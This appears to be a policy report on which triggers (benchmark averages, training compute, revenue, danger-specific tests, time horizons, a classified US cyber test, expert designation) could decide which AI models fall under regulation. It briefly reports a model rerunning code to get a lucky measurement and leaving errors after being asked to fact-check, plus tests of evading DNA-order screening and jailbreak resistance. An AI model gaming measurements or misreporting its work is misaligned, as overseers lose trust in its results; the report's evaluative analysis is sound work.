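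The link between a high average and a dangerous capability matters more under some rules than others. Under the AI Act, a good measure of general ability helps a lot in identifying models with high-impact capabilities, although Recital 111 says that tests should also predict systemic risk. The link matters even more for a company threshold on help with biological weapons, where general ability is relevant only as a sign of that one skill.

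### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the extent that its results support a claim about what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A written driving test measures knowledge of the rules of the road well but the ability to park poorly.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but want more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Treating a high average on science, mathematics and programming tests as evidence of danger goes much further beyond what the tests measure.

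Benchmark designers often leave such questions open. With a team of 29 experts, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They found that 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave any evidence of validity, 31 per cent compared the test with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

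To show that a benchmark score is a valid legal threshold, a regulator would first have to define the danger the score is meant to predict. Company policies are often little help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them and found that thresholds often use words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Without such a condition, nobody can check whether a score predicts severe risk.

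The regulator would then have to compare the average with the results of a more thorough examination, such as a trial in which people attempt parts of a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The examiners would have to include models that score below the threshold, because the rule would exempt them. They would also need many such models. In the four-benchmark data from Hobbhahn and colleagues, 24 models score below GPT-4o, the reference model. Even if examiners found none of the 24 dangerous, up to 12 per cent of models below such a threshold could still be dangerous, at the 95 per cent confidence level and treating the 24 as a random sample.

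### Dangerous knowledge rises with general ability

The best-known evidence for a link between high averages and dangerous capability comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024). They used principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary ability tests, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K, into one general score per model. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

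In these models, dangerous knowledge tended to rise with general ability, as other knowledge did. WMDP scores had correlations with the general score of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues print these as negative numbers because they count a wrong answer on WMDP as the safer result.) The correlation was only 0.78 for GPQA, which regulators would be more likely to regard as a test of general ability.

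Much dangerous knowledge is ordinary science put to a bad use, so a model that can't answer basic biology questions or follow a long set of instructions is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult laboratory procedure. A low average is therefore fair evidence that a model has little dangerous knowledge.

The correlations probably overstate how well an average would work near a threshold. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. The correlation may disappear among models of similar strength, as it did between MMLU-Pro and MATH level 5. WMDP also uses the same multiple-choice format as several of the ability tests, so practice with that format raises scores on both.

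The average also had little advantage over training compute, a simpler measure. Where Ren and colleagues could estimate compute, it correlated with the three WMDP scores at 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86. A regulator who wanted only to predict dangerous knowledge in those models could have used compute instead of ability tests.

More recent evidence covers what models can do as well as what they know. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that index, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. It also rose above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own general index. This would be expected if general ability drives skill at cyberattacks, but one model that improved at both is much weaker evidence than a correlation across many models.

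### What the questions are about

A test can predict a dangerous capability without including questions about it, but such questions would be more direct evidence. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) set out to count them in public benchmarks. They checked each of 194,955 benchmark questions to see which of 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies from the European Code of Practice it tests.

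The questions came from six benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, BBQ (a test of social bias), and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). Prandi and colleagues left out programming and mathematics tests because they thought these had little direct relevance to safety.

The researchers used an AI model to label the whole collection of questions, since there were far too many to label by hand. To choose the model, they had human experts and three AI models label the same sample of 597, then picked the model that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

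The researchers also decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of the four main systemic risks in the code. The table compares their coverage figure for each risk with the number of questions on the capabilities most directly involved.

| Systemic risk | Coverage reported (% of all questions) | Questions on the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
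| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7 | 17 on these weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8 | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4 | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

Most of the questions the judge considered relevant to the code were about false statements or unreliable answers. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide enough evidence of compliance. Their counts support this conclusion, but the coverage percentages deserve little trust.

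The 1.7 per cent for weapons comes mostly from labels for general tendencies, including one given to 1,857 questions that supposedly test whether a model would use its abilities harmfully. Nearly all of these questions are from Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge gave this label to about three-quarters of the questions. The judge almost certainly made a systematic mistake, because the exam consists of difficult academic questions with fixed answers. Prandi and colleagues instead treat the result as a sign of the exam's forward-looking design.

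The judge may also have missed relevant questions. It missed about a quarter of the experts' capability labels, and the check on the sample provides almost no evidence about rare categories. If only 17 questions in the whole collection concern weapons, a random sample of 597 would be unlikely to contain one. MMLU has entire subjects on virology and computer security, yet the judge found only 16 questions there on weapons and 29 on offensive cyber skills. Many questions in those subjects are harmless, but a stricter or looser judge could have produced quite different numbers.

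Another problem is that more than half of the collection appears to be practice material that never affects a model's score. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, but the test that models take has 14,042. Their total exactly equals the sum of the test questions, MMLU's 99,842 practice questions and its two small development sets.

Ordinary benchmarks probably don't have many questions about weapons or escaping human control, so an average of Hobbhahn and colleagues' four tests is at best indirect evidence of danger. That evidence fails when something changes the tested abilities but not the dangerous ones, or the reverse. For example, if a developer removed weapons-related material from a model's training data, the model could keep a high average while knowing much less about weapons.

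### Models whose danger does not match their average

Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. Vanschoren, who also worked on the four-benchmark proposal, sees the average as one of two triggers, alongside tests that look directly for harmful behaviour. Under this scheme, a model with a low average would still get closer tests if quick checks suggested that it could manipulate people or escape control.

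Vanschoren doesn't name a low-scoring model that is dangerous. The most relevant evidence comes from cybersecurity, where an attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. According to Epoch AI, the start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased as discoveries by Mythos Preview. Small models are cheap to run, so an attacker could use many of them at once to search for flaws.

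The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked software library, had reportedly used several AI code scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. If models with much lower averages can already find most flaws, a threshold set to catch only models like Mythos Preview would be too high for this danger.

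The case is suggestive but incomplete, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it in a large program, and AISLE's claim doesn't extend to exploiting the flaws. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage is in exploitation, where Epoch AI found it much better than GPT-5.5. General ability may therefore matter more for one of the two steps, finding flaws or exploiting them, than for the other, and a single average cannot show this difference.

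Strong models can perform poorly on a dangerous task. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can complete a simulated cyberattack from beginning to end. In results that Epoch AI collected, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. A threshold at GPT-4o's average would cover all five, because all are far more capable than GPT-4o in general. The benchmark gives no credit for partial success, so a model that scores zero may still have some hacking skill, but the five models clearly do not pose the same danger.

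General ability was also a poor guide to one dangerous skill in biology. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, but it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 at evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material.

An average is also a poor guide to whether users can draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Ren and colleagues measured how well models resisted three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. More capable models were slightly less resistant, but the correlations, between −0.28 and −0.43, are too weak to predict how any particular model would behave.

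### The evidence behind threshold decisions in 2026

Companies with much more information than a public leaderboard provides have had to decide whether their own models crossed dangerous thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which doesn't mention a benchmark score, covers any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

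The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes it as OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. In an announcement, OpenAI said it had concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" abilities at this level. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. A regulator could not have learned this from Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index, which was one point below that of Claude Opus 5.5.

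#### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and another for models that can help expert teams create new weapons that could cause far greater harm. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but it applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

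The evidence on new weapons differed by type of test. Mythos Preview did well on most automated tests of biological knowledge and was the first model to nearly match leading experts at designing biological sequences. But specialists who questioned it at length found that it made experiments too complicated and struggled to tell feasible plans from infeasible ones. In a separate trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. All their plans had critical shortcomings, as did those the model produced by itself, while experts consistently produced largely feasible plans.

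The automated scores alone would have given Anthropic much more reason to declare the threshold crossed. Trials with people revealed weaknesses in the model's judgement that the scores did not. The trials also had limits, since only two experts examined the model's knowledge of chemical weapons, and Anthropic ran the longer trials on an earlier version of the model.

In June 2026 Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In an outside review of the decision on the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of Anthropic's case rested on the model's failures in tests run by people.

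#### Automated AI research

Mythos Preview is an even clearer example of how high scores can fail to prove an ability. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous levels of skill, since a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up AI research dramatically. Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all of them. In one task, it made code run about 400 times as fast, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of human work. The company concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold.

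It nevertheless judged, mainly from staff's experience of using the model in their daily work, that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. After one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement. In another case, it wrote a technical tutorial with serious factual errors, and some remained after the user asked it to check the facts. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting tools.

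This is thin evidence for such an important decision. The survey was small, and a company officer made the final judgement based on conversations with colleagues and on watching how research was progressing. The company admits that the basis for this judgement is hard for outsiders to follow. But the examples show why a score on well-defined tasks can mislead, because research also requires choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong, and both skills are hard to score.

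Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores played a part in this decision, but Anthropic explained that the rate at which the index rises is mainly useful for ruling out that AI is accelerating progress, which it can do when overall progress has not accelerated. If progress has accelerated, the company still has to investigate whether AI or something else is the cause. Most of the benchmarks in the index are internal, so public scores influenced the decision only indirectly.

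### What low and high scores can establish

Anthropic's reasoning about its index applies to averages more generally. If a dangerous task requires general ability, a model without it can't do the task, but a model with plenty of it may still lack something else the task requires.

The correlations from *Safetywashing* can be used to estimate the size of this difference. The estimate assumes a large group of models whose general scores and dangerous-knowledge scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.86, and counts the tenth of models with the most dangerous knowledge as dangerous. The table shows how three thresholds on the general score would perform. The middle one covers roughly the same share of models as GPT-4o's score does in the four-benchmark data.

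| Models covered by the threshold | Dangerous models missed | Covered models that are dangerous | Exempt models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.4% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Top 27% | 7% | 35% | 0.9% |
| Top 10% | 37% | 63% | 4% |

With the middle threshold, fewer than 1 in 100 exempt models are dangerous, but only about a third of covered models are dangerous. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is not dangerous than a high score is evidence that it is. This is partly because the example assumes that few models are dangerous. If most leading models had the dangerous ability, a high score would be stronger evidence of it.

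The protection weakens quickly as the threshold rises. A threshold that covers only the top tenth of models would miss more than a third of the dangerous ones. The average also seems likely to be less closely related to real danger than to multiple-choice answers about dangerous subjects, which would weaken the protection. If its correlation with real danger were 0.6, the middle threshold would miss about 30 per cent of the dangerous models instead of 7 per cent.

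An average well below those of the weakest models known to be dangerous can justify exempting a model from costly examinations. It doesn't justify exempting a model trained specifically for biology or hacking, because the model's skill in that field may be far above its general level. A low average is also an unsafe basis for exemption when the concern is a task such as finding software flaws, where many cheap attempts can make up for limited ability.

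A high benchmark average justifies a closer look at a model but proves very little about any particular danger. It is least informative about the newest models, because they all score far above any threshold low enough to be safe. To assess these models, the regulator needs evidence about the specific danger.

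## Other triggers: training compute, company size and tests of specific dangers

Besides a benchmark average, a regulator can consider how much computing went into a model, how large its developer is, how the model does on tests for one kind of harm, or what experts conclude after examining it. Bommasani and colleagues show that other fields of law use similar triggers. American workplace rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. The Clean Air Act requires permits for certain kinds of plant that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, as measured by a laboratory. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users.

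Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start with the quantity closest to the rule's purpose. Lawmakers should then consider when it becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. For AI, it also matters how a developer could stay below the threshold and what the measurement costs.

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. A developer can estimate the figure with one multiplication. For every token of training text, the computer performs about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model), two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction:

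training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will cover the model. An outsider can also check the compute figure against the hardware. DeepSeek reported that the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.7 million chip-hours. To match the formula, each chip would have had to average about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is plausible for that chip. A company that rents out chips knows how many hours a customer used, but not necessarily what the customer used them for.

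Legislators chose compute for these reasons. It also separates large models from small ones fairly well, and in the 26 models that Ren and colleagues studied, it tracked dangerous knowledge about as closely as the ability tests did. It works less well among strong models. The table compares the EU's threshold with the four-benchmark composite for three models whose developers have published the necessary numbers.

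| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Composite | At or above GPT-4o (0.993)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.523 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.108 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.827 | Yes |

The two triggers give different results for all three models. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored much higher with less than a tenth of the compute. More efficient methods explain part of the difference. Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, may explain another part. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on examples generated by its reasoning model R1, and the formula leaves out the compute that went into R1.

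#### What counts as training

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a compute threshold has to settle several questions, including whether to count R1's compute. Training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier point, so a rule has to specify whether the lost compute counts. If a model keeps learning after release, training never clearly ends. A company could also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then build an equally capable model below the threshold.

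These details can decide whether a law covers a model. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 operations on the first stage of training, just under the EU's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that later stages take 10 to 20 per cent of the total. At 15 per cent, the total is 1.06 × 10^25, so the model is covered only if the later stages count. SB 53 counts them. Where laws leave such details unspecified, two states with the same threshold could treat the same model differently, and developers will prefer the interpretation that exempts them.

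#### Computing spent after training

A more basic problem is that models can now improve their answers by reasoning for longer, which uses computing power after training has ended. OpenAI introduced this approach with o1 in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered the smaller o1-mini, and that o3-mini is unlikely to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. In the four-benchmark data, o3-mini ranks first and o1-mini third, so a threshold at 10^26 would probably have missed the highest scorer.

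In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, but models can stay below a training-compute threshold this way. Ansari describes three other ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a model that is already trained.

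A regulator could instead monitor the computing used to run models. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already on the market. None would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers every year, because chips become cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would distract regulators from the most advanced systems. The threshold can therefore miss efficient new models while unnecessarily covering large but ordinary ones.

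Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an inexpensive first filter, and Ansari largely agrees. A compute threshold also suits duties that begin during training, such as protecting a model from theft, because a benchmark average would come too late.

### Company revenue and spending

SB 53 covers frontier developers based on training compute and places more duties on those with high revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents.

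A revenue test costs almost nothing to apply because companies already calculate their revenue and auditors check it. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting itself up. But revenue mainly shows who can afford to comply, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the world's most capable model and avoid the heavier duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the trigger on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. They argue that any technical proxy for a model's ability will fail when methods change, whereas frontier development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars whichever method a company uses. They estimate that only five to ten American firms do it. Testing a finished model also would not reveal risks that arise from how a company behaves, such as poorly guarded research secrets or employees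 sabotaging safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers as firms, partly because their products change quickly.

Bommasani and colleagues appear to disagree, since they consider thresholds based on general company characteristics undesirable. They point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by headcount, and that such thresholds would cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. This is a good objection to thresholds based on headcount, but a weak one to thresholds based on AI spending, which would exclude a supermarket chain that is just trying out a chatbot.

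Their other example, DeepSeek, is harder to answer, because a comparatively small company can build an influential model. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Annual spending would include that earlier work, so it is a better trigger than the cost of one training run. A spending trigger would still miss a small team that further trains a free model for a dangerous purpose.

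California is still deciding which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the choices the state faces in carrying out the law, which has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

### Tests of specific dangers

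AI developers try to test for specific dangers as directly as they can, but they can't let a model attack a power grid to see whether it succeeds. They break the threat into tasks they can test safely, compare the model with people, and set a score that serves as an early warning, but someone still has to judge what the results mean.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, described in the previous section, illustrates each step. The threat was a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, the tasks were pieces of research with measurable results, and the point of comparison was hours of human work. If a model fell well short on these tasks, the company could clear it without further study.

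Claude Mythos Preview did too well for that in April 2026, so the decision rested mainly on the judgement of Anthropic's staff. Later that year, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. METR cautioned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

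The process began with numbers and ended with a judgement. This is usual for tests of specific dangers, because the early-warning score is deliberately set below the level of capability that would be dangerous. A law could safely use such a score to require closer study, but using it to impose the heaviest duties would be harder, because reasonable experts could disagree about the same results.

These tests track danger better than a benchmark average does, but they are harder to check and more expensive, because they need specialists, human volunteers and sometimes secure facilities. A developer can also make a model look harmless by giving it poor tools or too little time. Bommasani and colleagues call triggers based on risk evaluations promising but ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough. They suggest learning from the tests that British and American government institutes run before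 a model's release, and using outside auditors to hold companies to the same standard.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different objection, that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such properties may appear during training. They argue that a law that applies only after a model fails a danger test would begin too late to help society understand the danger. This is a strong argument against making these tests the only trigger, but not against using them on models that another trigger has already selected.

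### Time horizons

METR also publishes a more general measure of what a model can do by itself, called its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

To calculate the horizon, METR has models attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to their successes and failures:

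chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log H − log T)))

Here T is the time a person needs to complete the task, H is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but uses human time instead of estimated difficulty.

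A legal threshold based on time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, would have to specify the success rate. In METR's original study of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take people about an hour, but reached 80 per cent only on tasks of about 15 minutes. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a success rate of 50 per cent, or much less, while a company that wants to replace an employee needs a higher one.

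*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November 2026. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If a regulator set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, and the trend continued, a public model would cross it in about two months.

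A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index value of 166, and it is directly relevant to dangers that require long independent work, such as automated AI research. It is less relevant to dangers such as advice on making a weapon, where a person does the work and the model only has to answer questions.

The measure is also becoming harder to maintain. Having three people each attempt fifty 27-hour tasks would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. METR therefore relies partly on estimates of how long people would take for its longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models already usually match or beat the people tested.

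Tasks without a clear right answer remain the largest gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models extensively on problems that a program can check, so models may improve faster on those problems than in judgement. Meeting a 27-hour threshold on checkable tasks would not show that a model could do 27 hours of ordinary research, which includes deciding what to investigate.

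### A classified threshold for cyber capability

The United States government has adopted a trigger based on tests of one danger, but it has kept the tests and the threshold secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.

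The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which they choose together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A test of this kind measures cyber capability directly, which addresses one of the main complaints against averages. Publishing realistic attack tasks could help attackers and would make the tasks more likely to leak into training data, but the government has kept much more than the tasks secret.

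#### What is known by December 2026

The government completed the framework around 1 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost models that anyone can download. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

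The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the text and learn the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. They include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government refused despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore still don't know what score makes a model "covered", or whether the process combines several scores into one.

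The reported exemption for cheaper open models is hard to reconcile with a rule about cyber capability. Cheap models may already recognise many software flaws, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The government may have had good reasons for the exemption, such as the difficulty of reviewing models that many people modify, but nobody can assess those reasons without the text of the rule.

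#### Objections to the secrecy

Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses a classified threshold. They can ask, but the answer would not tell them how close a later model might come to it. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can on federal standards. Taking part poses a further problem for foreign developers, who must hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

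The secrecy may also favour large companies, because a company that has read the rules can plan around them while its smaller competitors have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government showed the framework to big developers and largely left out those who build open models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, but they would be less independent of the government, because they depend on the Defense Department,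 which includes the NSA.

Mistakes matter more if the framework is less voluntary than the order states. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework amounts to licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials approved. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

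These steps show why a company might hesitate to refuse. They don't show how the framework works, because the government took them before completing it. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the public has no rules to judge it by and that an administration could use an unpublished standard to favour one company over another.

The government could answer much of this criticism without revealing any test questions. It could publish the number of tasks, the scoring method, the expected error and a procedure for appeals. It could also name one existing model above the threshold and one below it, which would give developers a rough idea of where the threshold lies without letting them practise for the test.

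### Expert alerts and evaluators inside companies

Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if a numerical trigger has missed it. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects such a risk, and the Commission can then weigh the factors in Annex XIII. One of those factors is the model's reach, and the Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market.

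DeepSeek-V3, for example, falls well short of the compute threshold, so the presumption does not apply, but the panel could cite its benchmark scores and wide use in an alert. A developer can't avoid such an alert simply by staying below a single threshold. However, the outcome is harder for the developer to predict than under a fixed threshold, and experts may notice a model only after its release. The provider can ask for reconsideration, which at least forces the Commission to defend its reasons.

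Experts outside a company may also lack the most important evidence, so some evaluators now work inside. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, which followed in November.

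An evaluator with this access can read internal results, talk to researchers and see how much compute a test used. This makes it harder for a company to hide that a test was weak or that a model passed it. The evaluator can also test a model during training, when it may not yet have a public benchmark score.

The weakness is that evaluators can't publish everything they learn. When METR assessed research acceleration, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. That is a legitimate concern, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check the reasoning behind them.

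Unlike bank examiners, whom banks must admit, these evaluators need an invitation from the AI company and have to negotiate with it over what they may see. A law could use their findings as a trigger only if it guaranteed their access and required them to report to the authority.

### Combining triggers

The table compares these triggers with a public benchmark average.

| Trigger | When it is known | Who can check it | A way to stay below it | What it tracks | Cost |
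|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark average | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Lose a few points | General ability | Low |
| Training compute | Before training | Data-centre operators, in part | Distillation, or more computing in use | Scale of training | Very low |
| Company revenue or AI spending | Each year | Auditors | Sell little, or build cheaply | Resources | Very low |
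| Tests of one danger | Usually after training | Evaluators with special access | Weak prompts or tools | One dangerous ability | High |
| Time horizon | After training | Evaluators who have the tasks | Weak prompts or tools | Independent work, mostly in software | High |
| Classified cyber test | Before release | The government | Decline to take part | Cyber capability | Not public |
| Expert designation | Often after release | The provider, through an appeal | Withhold evidence | Whatever the experts consider relevant | Moderate |

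A law that uses two of these triggers must specify whether a model has to meet both or only one. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue figures. The AI Act covers a model that exceeds the compute figure or that the Commission designates. A rule that required both 10^25 operations and GPT-4o's composite score would cover none of Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, while a rule that required either would cover all three.

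A rule that applies only above both thresholds is easier to avoid, because a developer has to stay below only one of them. It suits expensive duties that a regulator wants to reserve for a few companies. A rule that applies above either threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. The extra coverage is acceptable when the first consequence is a closer examination, but much harder to justify when it is a delayed release.

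## How a rule can allow for measurement error

Speed cameras, grocery scales and laboratory tests for banned drugs all give imperfect readings, yet laws impose penalties based on them. Authorities in those fields estimate the error, decide who gets the benefit of the doubt when a reading is near the limit, and write that decision into the rule. A regulator could treat a benchmark average the same way.

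### Guard bands

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out the usual methods. The simplest is to treat the measured value as the true value. The guide calls this "shared risk", because either side may suffer from a mistake. When the measured value falls at the limit, the decision has about a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

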